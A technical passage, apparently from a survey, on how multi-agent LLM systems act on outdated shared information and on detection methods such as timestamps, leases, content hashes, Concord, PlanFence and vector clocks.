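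He measured this by giving agents the old and the new value in turn and comparing their decisions. In a controlled test on ticket priorities, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In cases from his logs, whether the decision changed depended heavily on the agent's role. A reviewer, which assessed a shared document, changed its decision in all 43 cases. An engineer that could also read the original ticket changed its decision in 18 of 33 cases. An editor that wrote its own text regardless of what it had read changed its decision in none of 100 cases. A language model judged the written answers from the logs, and a person who checked 60 of these judgments agreed with 59.

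A count of stale generations can therefore greatly overstate how many decisions went wrong. A count of zero in one run also does not show that the same agents would avoid stale generations in the next, because they may read and write in a different order.

### How often it happens

In Khan's GPT-4o sessions, stale generation occurred at rates of 1%, 35% and 100% in three tasks, with 100 sessions each. In the 1% task, a planner wrote a plan and an executor then acted on it, strictly in turn. The one failure probably happened because an agent reread a record when it was not supposed to. In the 100% task, an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either could write to it, which practically guaranteed the fault. Khan designed these two tasks to produce extreme rates. In the 35% task, a chain of three agents reported a ticket, set its priority and resolved it, and their reading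 and writing sometimes overlapped. That rate is less predetermined, but it comes from only one arrangement of agents, so none of the three rates shows how common stale generation is in general.

His other results suggest that stale generation depends almost entirely on whether agents share data that changes. He built six more scenarios from public templates for agent systems. Five of them had no shared record that agents could change, and stale generation never occurred in 500 sessions. In the sixth, three agents read and wrote a common workspace, and stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions. He also searched 600 of the MAST recordings and found no cases, but few of them had one agent reading something that another later changed.

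Khan has not found a deployed framework that keeps an old copy of shared memory while a model generates. LangGraph and Letta both fetch the current state before each generation. This lowers the risk of stale data in memory that the framework manages, but it does less for files and command results that an agent obtained through a tool, which stay in its context unchanged, as in the canary trace.

Agents have plenty of opportunity to conflict. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) submitted by AI agents. For 79.4% of them, another agent's pull request was open at the same time. Many of these probably touched unrelated code, so the figure measures overlap in time, not faults.

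*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with and without parallel helper agents. It lists problems with shared state and merging as one of four main types of failure. On short bug-fixing tasks, Claude Code solved 83% without helpers and 59% with them. Stale facts may not account for the whole drop, because helpers can also fail for simpler reasons. In one Kimi Code run, for example, the main agent waited for 20 helpers until its time ran out and never assembled their work.

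### The lost update in deer-flow

The clearest case in published software is a lost update in deer-flow, ByteDance's agent application. In May 2026 a user reported that the to-do list was visible while the agents worked but vanished when they finished. Deer-flow runs on LangGraph, in which the steps of a program share a set of named values. According to *INVALID CONCURRENT GRAPH UPDATE*, a page in LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, a value returned by a step normally overwrites the stored one. If several parallel steps return values for the same name, LangGraph stops with an error unless the developer supplied a reducer, a rule for combining values.

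The error did not prevent the loss here because the two writes came at different stages. Earlier steps had filled the to-do list, and LangGraph replaced it when a later step returned an update with an empty list. Khan reproduced the loss on an unmodified copy of LangGraph without any language model, so a model's mistake cannot have caused it. Two to-do items disappeared under the default rule, and both remained when he added deer-flow's own reducer.

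He classes this as a lost update and does not claim that it meets his condition for stale generation. The later step would erase the list however long it waited, so this is not a race between two agents either. But it shows that a widely used framework can discard shared information without reporting an error. He found the error for parallel writes mentioned in the issues or pull requests of 34 outside projects, but silent losses are harder to trace because they leave no message to search for.

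The repair caused a new problem because another component also declared the to-do list as a shared value, but with a different type, and LangGraph did not allow both declarations. Removing the reducer would have brought back the original bug, so the developers had to make both components use the same definition of the list.

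## Detecting that an observation is out of date

When deer-flow lost its to-do list, no error message appeared, and most facts go out of date without one too. An agent that holds a copy of a fact therefore needs some other sign that the source has changed. Designers can choose from seven main signals, but none is completely reliable.

| Signal | What it tells an agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
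| Timestamp | How old an observation is | Whether anything has changed since |
| Expiry time | When to stop using a copy | Changes before that time |
| Lease | That no other agent should change a record for a set period | Changes by anyone who ignores the lease |
| Version number | That somebody has issued a new version | Changes that no software recorded |
| Content hash | That the source differs from the copy | A change that somebody has since reversed |
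| Change notification | That the source has just changed | Changes whose message got lost |
| Re-reading | What the source returns now | Changes after the reading |

### Timestamps and clock error

A timestamp shows an observation's age only if it records when the system made the observation, not when the system stored it. In the warehouse system of Yammine and colleagues, encoding one clip takes almost 12 seconds, so an entry timestamped at storage would look about 12 seconds newer than it is.

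Comparing timestamps from different machines is harder because their clocks disagree. Suppose each clock is off by at most e in either direction. A timestamp t then means that the true time was somewhere between t − e and t + e. If robot A stamps its report t(A) and robot B stamps its report with the later time t(B), A's observation certainly came first only if A's latest possible time is before B's earliest possible time:

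t(A) + e < t(B) − e,  which is the same as  t(B) − t(A) > 2e

Suppose each clock can be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds. A reports aisle 7 clear at 9:00:00.00, and B reports it blocked at 9:00:00.08. If A's clock is 50 milliseconds slow and B's is 50 milliseconds fast, A actually looked at 9:00:00.05 and B at 9:00:00.03. A fleet manager that keeps the report with the later timestamp would then discard A's report, even though A's observation is newer. If the timestamps were more than 100 milliseconds apart, the later timestamp would always belong to the newer observation.

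*Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2013) describes a Google database whose clock service accounts for this error by returning the earliest and latest possible time instead of a single value. The error e usually varied between 1 and 7 milliseconds. Each machine checked its clock every 30 seconds against servers with GPS receivers or atomic clocks, and allowed for a drift of up to 200 microseconds per second between checks. Drift therefore added up to 6 milliseconds to e, and network delay added about one more. Before showing anyone the result of a transaction, Spanner waits until the transaction's timestamp has definitely passed, which takes at least 2e on average. A transaction that starts afterwards therefore always gets a later timestamp.

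Most robot fleets have no atomic clocks, but they can use the method with a larger error. Google Cloud's *TrueTime and external consistency* describes a version of Spanner for customers' own machines, where the error depends on clock drift and the round-trip time to a central time server. AWS's *ClockBound* reports an earliest and a latest possible time, and whether the clock is synchronized. A warehouse could avoid comparing clocks by having the map server number the reports as they arrive. But the numbers give only the order of arrival, and a robot with a poor connection may deliver the oldest observation last.

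Language models often make poor use of timestamps, even accurate ones. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested models on conversations in which a user asks about something that a tool looked up earlier, varying how much time had passed. People judged whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool again. On 3,016 cases where the judges clearly agreed, none of 18 models scored above 65% for matching their choice, while random guessing would score 50%. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, even when the old answer was still good enough. A general reminder to consider elapsed time did little, but training small models on the human choices helped a lot. Newer models may do better, but a designer shouldn't assume that an agent will act on a date just because it is in the context.

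### Age of information and age of incorrect information

Engineers who work on sensor networks call the time since the latest received observation the age of information. At time t it is

age(t) = t − U(t)

where U(t) is the timestamp of the last update that arrived. This number grows steadily until the next update, even if the record is still correct. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, proposed a second measure that counts only the time spent in error:

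age of incorrect information(t) = t − V(t) if the record is wrong at time t, and 0 if it is right

V(t) is the last time the record was right. For example, a monitor may show a normal temperature while a machine overheats. The damage gets worse the longer the error lasts, but counting errors would give the first second and the hundredth the same weight. In the general form of the measure, a designer can make the penalty grow faster than linearly with time, or ignore errors that are small or brief.

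The two ages can move in opposite directions, as in this timeline for aisle 7, where reports arrive without delay:

| Time | What happens | Record | Age of information | Age of incorrect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | A robot sees the aisle clear | Clear | 0 s | 0 s |
| 9:01:20 | The aisle is still clear | Clear | 80 s | 0 s |
| 9:01:30 | Another robot sees it clear | Clear | 0 s | 0 s |
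| 9:01:35 | A vehicle stops in the aisle | Clear | 5 s | 0 s |
| 9:01:45 | The vehicle is still there | Clear | 15 s | 10 s |
| 9:02:00 | A robot reports the vehicle | Blocked | 0 s | 0 s |

The record was right when it was 80 seconds old and wrong when it was 15 seconds old. A rule that rejected entries older than 30 seconds would have made the wrong choice both times. Age is more useful when combined with a rate of change, because together they give a probability that the fact still holds.

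An agent cannot calculate the age of incorrect information for its own record, because it would have to know whether the record is wrong. A sender can sometimes calculate it for the receiver. In the model of Maatouk and colleagues, the receiver acknowledges every message, so the sender can compare the receiver's current record with the source. Sending an update at every step minimizes both this age and the age of information if messages use no scarce resources. If they do, a sender that minimizes the age of information wastes some messages repeating what the receiver already has on record.

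This waste can be large. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas et al., 2025) cites a drone-control study that used the age and value of information to filter out redundant commands. Filtering cut data transmission by more than 60% while the drones remained under effective control. *AoI-MDP* (Ding, Xu et al., 2025) gave a simulated underwater vehicle's planner the observation delay and rewarded it for keeping the average age of its information low. This improved data collection and reduced energy use, but such a reward also encourages new readings when nothing has changed.

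Some papers use "stale" to mean only that an observation is old. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes replacing all but an agent's most recent tool results with placeholders. It calls the hidden results stale but does not claim that they are wrong or useless. Results on this kind of masking are therefore of little help in detecting facts that have changed.

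### Expiry times and leases

An expiry time is the moment after which agents should stop using a copy. Whoever sets it must guess how soon the source will change. If it is too late, agents keep using a stale copy until that time. If it is too early, they refetch facts that have not changed.

Web servers send expiry rules in a header called Cache-Control, but the rules work only if software follows them. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested the tools that AI services use to fetch web pages. They served a page under 19 different header settings and asked about it again up to 80 minutes later. OpenAI's tool reused its copy for about 30 minutes regardless of the header. xAI's tool never fetched the page again during this test, even when the header prohibited storing a copy. Anthropic's tool also ignored the header at first, but from October 17, 2026, it fetched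 test pages with that prohibition again for every question. It still reused pages whose header only required checking with the server before reuse. None of the services showed users how old a copy was, although Anthropic's API gives developers the retrieval time.

A lease gives an agent the right to use or change a record for a limited time. If the agent crashes, other agents can use the record once the lease runs out. Spanner uses ten-second leases to ensure that each group of database copies has only one leader at a time. A new leader must not start until the old one's lease has definitely ended, so the system must also allow for clock error.

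Lease lengths are harder to set for language models because nobody knows in advance how long a model will take. In the design described in *Token Coherence*, an agent gets 30 seconds to change a document. If it has not saved by then, the coordinating software treats the agent as crashed, restores the last saved version and lets another agent write. On overloaded machines, where model responses took more than 20 seconds, the software repeatedly discarded valid work because the timer ran out before the model had finished. A longer lease would prevent this but make other agents wait longer after a real crash. A similar problem occurred on a much larger scale in the AWS outage, when healthy servers lost their leases because the renewal checks had stopped working.

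### Versions, hashes and notifications

A new version number doesn't always mean new content. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of coding agents' memory, describes a run in which an agent read an unchanged source file. The memory software recorded the reading as a new version and marked five earlier tool results as invalid. This single case doesn't show how common such false alarms are, but each one can make an agent repeat work or discard a good result.

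The study identified the false alarm by comparing content hashes. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's content. Identical files always have the same hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, different files practically never do. Comparing hashes therefore reveals a change even if the software that made it keeps no version numbers. But computing a hash requires reading the whole file, and any edit produces a new hash, whether it changes a comment or an important setting.

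Hashes also miss changes that were later reversed. Suppose a setting goes from 100 to 50 and back to 100 while an agent is working. The hash is the same before and after, so the agent's copy correctly counts as current, but other agents may have acted on 50 in the meantime. A version counter would have gone up by two. Storing both a hash and a counter adds little overhead and shows whether the value is different now and whether it was changed in between.

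With notifications, the source's software reports each change, so agents don't have to keep asking. But an agent that receives no notification can't tell whether nothing changed or a message was lost. The protocol in *Token Coherence* assumes that every notification arrives at least once and that the coordinating software never crashes. Neither is certain on a warehouse radio network, so notifications need a backup, such as an expiry time or an occasional check of the version.

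Re-reading seems to be the safest option, provided the agent's tool returns current data. Chen and colleagues asked four services for the current value of public counters that rise every few seconds or minutes. In the examples they highlight, Google's answers were almost always current, while OpenAI's were about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Even after OpenAI's tool had fetched a changed test page, about 60% of the follow-up answers still described the old version. An agent can therefore log old data with a new timestamp. Before a protected action, the agent should use a tool that bypasses stored copies, or at least one that reports when it retrieved the data.

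### Concord: repairing the agent's context

An agent can also keep using an old tool result after its software has detected the change. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) presents Concord, a system built to correct the agent's context itself. In the paper's example of the problem, an agent reads that orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent tells a customer that an order of 60 does not qualify for free shipping.

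Concord first records the source and version of each tool result, the part of the source that the agent read, and the result's position in the agent's context. It keeps an index in both directions, so it can find every result affected by a changed file, including those in other agents' contexts.

A watcher then looks for changes. The version for local files is attached to the agents' editing tool and compares SHA-256 hashes after each edit. If the content has changed, Concord checks whether the edited lines overlap with the lines an agent read, and marks only the overlapping results as stale. This avoids many false alarms in long files, but it can miss a change in meaning. For example, an agent might read that line 10 sets the threshold to 100, and somebody might then add a line 40 that resets it to 50. Concord does not mark the agent's result as stale because the edit does not overlap with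 line 10, so the agent has an accurate copy of that line but is wrong about the threshold.

Finally, Concord can refresh the stale text from the source, annotate it with a warning, suppress it in later prompts, or require the agent to read the source again. The tested version updates the text in place if the edit is small, for example if it keeps the same length and replaces no more than about a fifth of the words or word fragments. For larger edits, it removes the old text and tells the agent to read the file again.

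Liu and colleagues tested this on 40 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and replaced one or more of the necessary facts with plausible false ones. As soon as an agent had read a false fact, the test software restored the original. The file was then correct, but the agent's context still contained the false fact.

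The evaluation compared Concord with three alternatives. Untreated agents got no help. Agents in the alert condition received a one-line notice that the file had changed. Agents in the diff condition had to use a tool that showed the old and new text before they could answer. Further runs in which the file did not change show what the models could do under ideal conditions.

| Model | Condition | Correct out of 40 | Average steps | Total tokens |
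|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No change | 40 | 3.03 | 285,417 |
| | Untreated | 20 | 4.40 | 589,720 |
| | Alert | 26 | 4.33 | 609,750 |
| | Diff | 36 | 7.10 | 1,079,420 |
| | Concord | 40 | 4.03 | 502,596 |
| GLM 5.2 | No change | 40 | 3.70 | 219,753 |
| | Untreated | 15 | 4.68 | 408,511 |
| | Alert | 23 | 4.65 | 430,712 |
| | Diff | 31 | 6.73 | 663,430 |
| | Concord | 40 | 4.75 | 389,953 |
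| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No change | 40 | 4.58 | 410,820 |
| | Untreated | 24 | 5.60 | 562,851 |
| | Alert | 31 | 5.83 | 621,379 |
| | Diff | 38 | 8.20 | 903,032 |
| | Concord | 40 | 5.38 | 524,862 |

Across the three models, Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than the diff tool, and for each model it used slightly fewer than untreated agents did. It still used 28% to 77% more tokens than the runs without changes.

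The alert results are probably the most useful for developers who don't have Concord. With GLM 5.2, agents that reread a file after the alert answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases, compared with 6 of 22 for those that didn't. The agents chose whether to reread, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. Still, it suggests that software should require agents to reread a file after it changes, not just alert them to the change.

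Concord's perfect score is better evidence of repair than of detection. The watcher detects only edits made through one tool, so it would miss a person changing a file in a text editor or a script overwriting it. Developers could watch the whole file system instead, but for a remote database they may have to check at intervals, which can miss quick changes. The test included only edits made through that tool to local files, and these were artificial changes timed for just after an agent had read the file. Even under these conditions, 40 successes out of 40 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Concord also does not update any summary or plan that an agent has already made from the old text.

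### Resending everything or marking copies invalid

Keeping many agents up to date can use a lot of tokens. Processor designers solved a similar problem decades ago with a method called cache coherence. Each processor core keeps its own copies of data from memory, and when one core changes a value, the hardware marks the other copies as invalid. Another core fetches the new value only when it needs it. *Token Coherence* applies this method to agents that share documents.

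The paper compares it with software that puts the full text of every shared document into every agent's prompt at every step. With n agents, S steps and a document of d tokens, this uses n × S × d tokens. Five agents working for 50 steps with a document of 8,192 tokens use 2,048,000 tokens, even if the document never changes.

With invalidation, each agent fetches the document once, then at most once more after each change by another agent. For W changes, the agents fetch at most n + W(n − 1) copies in total. The paper uses a looser limit of n(n + W) copies, which guarantees a saving of at least 1 − (n + W)/S. With the same five agents and 50 steps, and five changes, the saving is at least 80%.

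Most of this saving does not require invalidation, however. Software could also send the new text to the other agents after each change and send nothing in between. For the same example, the costs would be:

| Method | Copies sent | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Resend the document to everyone at every step | 250 | 2,048,000 |
| Send the new text to everyone after each change | 25 | 204,800 |
| Send a 12-token notice after each change, and one agent fetches the new text | 10 | about 82,000 |

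Sending text only after a change saves 90%. Invalidation saves more if some agents don't need the new text before the next change. If all of them need it every time, invalidation saves slightly less, because it also sends notices.

In simulations with four agents, three documents and 40 steps, invalidation saved 95.0% compared with resending everything when 5% of the agents' actions were changes, and 84.2% when half were. It still saved 80.6% when every action was a change, because several changes between two readings require only one new copy. When 10% of actions were changes, invalidation saved 92.3%, while letting copies expire after ten steps saved only 70.2% because agents refetched unchanged documents. The simulations used no language models, and the agents picked documents at random, so savings in real projects may be quite different.

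Resending everything is safer in one way, because the next step corrects the error if a message gets lost, whereas an agent that misses an invalidation notice can keep using its old copy indefinitely. *Token Coherence* therefore proposes a limit on how many steps an agent may take before it must synchronize again, and reports that an automatic check of the protocol found no violations. But the paper's printed specification lets an agent read its copy any number of times without synchronizing, so developers who want this limit have to enforce it in their own code.

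## Detecting that a plan rests on superseded facts

An agent whose records are all current can still act on an outdated plan. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) illustrates this with a shipping order. A planning agent reads version 3 of the order and stores a plan to ship it. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4, but nobody replaces the plan. A second agent, the executor, later fetches the newest order record and the newest stored plan, and ships the order as planned. Both records pass a freshness check because each is the latest of its kind. Refreshing old tool results in the executor's context would not help, since the executor already has version 4.

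### Observation currency and derivation currency

Chen and colleagues give each shared record an owner, the only agent allowed to change it. For each input x of an action, three versions matter:

| Symbol | Meaning | Shipping example |
|---|---|---|
| F(x) | The version the planner used | 3 |
| C(x) | The version the executor holds | 4 |
| H(x) | The version the owner holds now | 4 |

An action has observation currency if C(x) = H(x) for every input, and derivation currency if F(x) = H(x) for every input. The action in the shipping example has observation currency but not derivation currency. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the planner reads version 4 of an order, which is the owner's current version, stores a plan to refund the customer, and hands it to an executor whose copy is still version 3. Following this plan is less dangerous, but the executor might still fill in a detail, such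 as the amount, from its old copy.

Refreshing the executor's memory changes C(x) but not F(x), so synchronizing, however often, is not enough for the executor to detect that its plan is outdated. It also needs a record of which versions the planner used.

### Following a plan's links back to its inputs

PlanFence, the program that Chen and colleagues built, gets these versions from links stored with the plan. Whenever the application saves a plan, it attaches the exact identifiers of the records it gave the planner. It does not ask the model what it relied on. The developer also declares which inputs matter for each protected action. When an agent is ready to act, PlanFence does the following:

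1. It notes which version of each declared input the executor holds.
2. It follows the plan's links back until it reaches a declared input on each branch, which gives the versions the planner used.
3. It asks the owners of all declared inputs for their current versions.
4. If all three versions match for every input, it releases the action.
5. Otherwise, it fetches any newer records the executor lacks and requests a new plan, which has to pass the same check. If the new plan fails too, it blocks the action.

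The links can run through several records. A planner may have read a colleague's review of an order without reading the order itself. Even if that review is the latest one, PlanFence follows its links and finds that it was based on version 3 of the order. PlanFence also searches the remaining branches after finding a version for every input. If a plan combines a review of version 3 with a price quote for version 4, a search that stopped at the quote would miss version 3 and wrongly approve the plan. PlanFence blocks the action in this case, and also when a linked record is missing or an owner does not reply.

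### Why a log of the executor's own reads is not enough

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes an earlier way to check inputs. S-Bus is a server through which agents read and write shared records. It logs the version of every record an agent fetches and rejects the agent's write if any other record the agent fetched has since changed. In one test, four agents designed a data pipeline together, each writing one component and reading the others. Without the check, 590 of 639 writes relied on an outdated component. With it, none of the 638 accepted writes did, but the server rejected nearly as many attempts as it accepted.

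S-Bus logs reads by session, so it can miss changes when one session hands a plan to another. Chen and colleagues tested it on 30 recorded decisions. When the same session planned and acted, S-Bus detected all 30 changes. When a different executor inherited the plan and then read the revised requirement, S-Bus detected none, because the executor's session had never fetched the old version. The same check detected all 30 once the application also supplied the versions the planner had read, so the checking logic was adequate and had lacked only those inputs. PlanFence detected 29 in each situation, because one trial timed out during startup each time. An application can pass the planner's versions to S-Bus separately at every handoff, while PlanFence reads them from the plan.

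Even within one session, agents often rely on records they fetched earlier. Khan found that only 26.1% of the records an agent drew on in a step had been fetched in that step. A log of the whole session contained 99.8% of the records agents reported using. But that figure depends on the agents' own reports, and a language model judged 32% of them to be false, while a human reviewer put the share at 49%.

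### Tests with live agents

Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows without any check, to see whether the problem arises by itself. In 28 of them, the plan was based on the original requirement, which had since changed. Three of those 28 executors also had an old copy of the requirement. The other 25 had the current one, and 15 of them took the wrong action while 10 took the right one. A model can therefore notice that the plan and the requirement don't match, but not reliably. The researchers chose this way of counting after looking at the runs, so the result shows that the problem exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

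A further test used 30 five-agent workflows involving reservations, order fulfillment and software deployment, with one requirement changed after planning. Executors that checked only freshness acted on the old plan every time. PlanFence detected the change, obtained a new plan and completed all 30 workflows correctly, as did a system that kept the same links in one central store.

The freshness-only result looks worse than it should, because those executors refreshed their records only after generating the action. In a later experiment, executors refreshed first, and 28 of 30 chose the correct action. But none of the workflows succeeded, because a later auditing agent still used the old requirement and undid the correct action. PlanFence also passes the checked inputs to the auditor. Nobody tested a team in which every agent refreshes before it generates, so it is unclear how much the links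 would add to that simpler precaution when the model reliably detects mismatches.

Allowing only one replan becomes a problem when the inputs keep changing. If changes arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and replanning takes δ seconds, the chance that none arrives during replanning is e^(−λδ). With a two-second delay and one change every four seconds, this predicts about 18 successes in 30 attempts, and PlanFence succeeded in 16. With two changes per second, it predicts fewer than one, and PlanFence blocked all 30. More replans would hardly help at that rate, because an agent would need about 55 attempts on average. PlanFence blocked no attempts when an unrelated record changed just as often.

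### When checking costs less than announcing every change

Owners can announce every change to all agents instead of having executors ask before each action. Each executor then already has the current versions and only needs to compare them with the plan's links. Which method sends less data depends on how often the inputs change.

Suppose there are N agents and ρ changes per protected action. Each change requires N − 1 announcements of c bytes. A check asks about d inputs at q bytes each, and does so ν times per action, for instance twice if the agent has to replan. The costs per action are

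announcing: ρ(N − 1)c  checking: νdq

Checking is cheaper when νdq < ρ(N − 1)c, which means that ρ must exceed

ρ* = νdq / ((N − 1)c)

For example, with five agents, one input, two rounds of checking, and queries twice as large as announcements, the threshold is 2 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 1 change per action. Adding agents lowers the threshold because each announcement has more recipients, and adding inputs raises it. The formula holds ν fixed, but frequent changes cause more replans and therefore more rounds.

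This threshold is in bytes, and Chen and colleagues did not fit it to their measured delays. They measured the delays by replaying recorded decisions for five agents over a simulated mobile connection, using delays recorded on AT&T's network. Each action had one declared input. The table gives medians per action, excluding the model's planning time.

| Target changes per action | Delay, announcing | Delay, PlanFence | Data, announcing | Data, PlanFence |
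|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms | 5.8 KiB | 5.8 KiB |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms | 11.6 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms | 23.5 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms | 65.8 KiB | 8.1 KiB |

PlanFence's delay stayed between 143 and 237 milliseconds, while the delay from announcing rose from 52 to 1,196. At one change per action, PlanFence sent less data but took longer, because the executor has to wait for the owners' replies just before acting. On this network, PlanFence therefore becomes faster at between one and four changes per action, a higher threshold than the one for data. A model call took about 600 milliseconds in the live tests, so the check adds a noticeable but tolerable wait.

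Sending announcements in batches is faster but unsafe. At four changes per action, announcing only every 16 steps cut the delay to 61 milliseconds, but 291 of 330 actions relied on outdated inputs. PlanFence's advantage disappears when an action depends on most of the shared records. With all eight records declared as inputs, its delay was 422 milliseconds, about the same as asking each owner for all its versions in one request.

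### Following the links forward

A system can also follow dependency links in the other direction, from a retracted belief to everything derived from it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps these links in a shared memory service. After a retraction, the service withdraws derived beliefs and sets summaries aside until an agent can rebuild them. If an agent has already acted on the belief, the service marks that action for a compensating one or, if nobody can reverse it, records the harm. In a test with 24 refund cases, MemTX was the only one of nine systems that caused no wrong refunds with any of five models.

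*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason failed. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws all affected records before repairing any of them, so agents can't use a bad one in the meantime. When the links between records were complete, this reduced exposure to invalid memories to zero, compared with 70% to 94% in systems that did not follow the links.

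Following links forward can remove a bad plan before any agent picks it up, whereas PlanFence detects it only when an agent is about to act. But the forward service needs a signal that the original fact has failed, and it can reach only the records it tracks, so it will miss a copy of the plan that an agent has saved to its own store. PlanFence can check that copy as long as its links are intact and the records they lead to are available. For an irreversible action, the backward check is probably safer because it does not depend on an earlier clean-up having reached every copy.

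### What the check depends on

All these systems need complete links, because a missing link can hide an outdated record. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested this with agents that publish software and other products. For example, a library may have passed its checks because the key used to sign one of its components was valid. If that key is later revoked, the notice identifies only the key, and the library's "passed" record still looks fine. Agents with an ordinary memory of facts published 62% of the products that had failed because of something they depended on. With Tether, a memory that stores dependency links and follows them back before showing a record, the figure was 0.3%. False links caused only unnecessary checks, but randomly deleting 5%, 10% and 20% of the links raised the figure to 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2%.

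In Tether, a language model writes the links, and it missed 16% to 34% of them when the dependency and the test result came up in different conversations. Models are also unreliable at reporting their own evidence. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had a model list the sources for each conclusion, then removed some sources and tested whether the model would still reach it. For summaries, the lists gave the wrong answer about two thirds of the time, almost always by indicating that a summary was still supported when it was not. Asking for sources sentence by sentence raised accuracy to between 88% and 100%. PlanFence avoids the problem by using ordinary code to log every record it gives the model.

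Logging every input leads to unnecessary replans. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, found that only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact were wrong. For example, if a robot can deliver through either aisle 7 or aisle 8, "delivery is possible" remains true when only aisle 7 is blocked. When a language model chose which links to keep, the kept links led to only about half of the downstream conclusions but at least 95% of the wrong ones. The same number of randomly chosen links led to about two thirds of the wrong ones. This saving depends on redundant inputs. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, a product passed only if everything it depended on passed, so every link mattered. Before a protected action, an extra replan usually does much less harm than a missed change, so it makes sense to log every input.

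Complete links aren't enough if the developer declares too few inputs. If the shipping action declares the order but not the delivery address, PlanFence doesn't check whether the address has changed. But if the developer declares an input for which the plan has no recorded version, PlanFence blocks the action.

PlanFence also assumes that owners are honest and know their own records. It verifies who sent a reply but not whether it is correct, so if an owner wrongly reported version 3 after the cancellation, the order would ship. Even an honest owner can be wrong, for example if a pallet has blocked an aisle and no robot has reported it. A decision can also be wrong when its inputs are current. In a control test by Chen and colleagues in which nothing changed, 2 of 30 recorded decisions were wrong, and PlanFence released them because their inputs were current.

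Finally, an input can change between the owner's reply and the action. In the tests with continuing changes, this happened for one of the 252 actions that PlanFence released, about 9 milliseconds after the reply arrived. To rule this out, the system that carries out the action would have to check the versions and act in a single step.

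## Detecting and resolving contradictions between stored records

A version check finds the newest copy of a record, but it doesn't determine what to believe when two records disagree. Suppose the shared map lists aisle 7 as clear and a robot now reports it blocked. Either the earlier entry was a mistake, or something has blocked the aisle since. If the entry was wrong, every plan based on it is suspect, and so are other reports from the robot that wrote it. If the aisle became blocked later, the entry was correct when written, and the plans based on it were sound when agents made them.

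### Mistaken then, or changed since

Belief revision corrects beliefs about a world that has not changed, while belief update brings beliefs up to date after the world has changed. Raising an employee's recorded salary by 5%, for instance, is an update, because the old figure was right until the raise. Katsuno and Mendelzon drew this distinction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, a chapter in a 1992 book edited by Gärdenfors. They argued that no single set of rules for rational belief change suits every application, although much of the earlier work had started from one.

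Revision and update can lead to different conclusions from the same new fact. Suppose a robot knows that one pallet has fallen into either aisle 7 or aisle 8, and then receives the message "aisle 7 is blocked".

| Possible state before the message | After revision | After update |
|---|---|---|
| 7 blocked, 8 clear | 7 blocked, 8 clear | 7 blocked, 8 clear |
| 7 clear, 8 blocked | Ruled out | 7 blocked, 8 blocked |

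If another robot has found the fallen pallet in aisle 7, the robot receiving the message should revise its beliefs. It can rule out the pallet being in aisle 8, so that aisle must be clear. If a truck has just parked in aisle 7, the robot should update its beliefs instead. The survey *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) explains that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update method takes each possible state separately and changes it as little as possible to fit the new fact. The pallet may therefore still be in aisle 8, and a robot that used revision would wrongly treat that aisle as clear.

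A message that contradicts a stored record often doesn't show, on its own, whether the world has changed or the record was already wrong. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a bird found to have a broken wing. The wing may have just broken, or the earlier belief that it was healthy may have been wrong all along.

Friedman and Halpern show in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that much of the difference between revision and update disappears if every statement includes its time. Later changes can make "aisle 7 is clear" false, but not "aisle 7 was clear at 9:00." A report that the aisle was blocked at 9:00 therefore calls for revision, while a report that it was blocked at any later time calls for an update. Friedman and Halpern also point out that update always attributes a surprising observation to a recent change. A robot that followed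 this rule would assume that the pallet fell shortly before anyone saw it, and would not question an hour-old plan that relied on the aisle.

### Vector clocks

Timestamps can put two records in the wrong order if the machines' clocks disagree. A vector clock avoids this by counting events instead of measuring time. For stored data, as Baquero (2020) explains in *Causality is Graphically Simple*, it is enough to count changes, and the result is then called a version vector. Each version of a record carries one number per writer, which is how many of that writer's changes it takes into account. In this example, robots A and B share a record of aisle 7, and A's number comes first:

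| Version | How it arises |
|---|---|
| [1,0] | A writes an entry |
| [1,1] | B receives A's entry and writes a new one |
| [2,1] | A receives B's entry and writes again |
| [2,0] | A writes again without having received B's entry |

A version supersedes another if none of its numbers is smaller and at least one is larger. [2,1] therefore supersedes [1,1], and a program can discard the older version. [2,0] and [1,1] are concurrent, because A's number is larger in the first and B's is larger in the second. Neither robot had seen the other's latest entry, so a program should not discard either version as outdated. To settle the conflict, a robot takes the larger number in each position, which gives [2,1], and adds one to its own number for the change. If B does this, the result is [2,2], which supersedes both.

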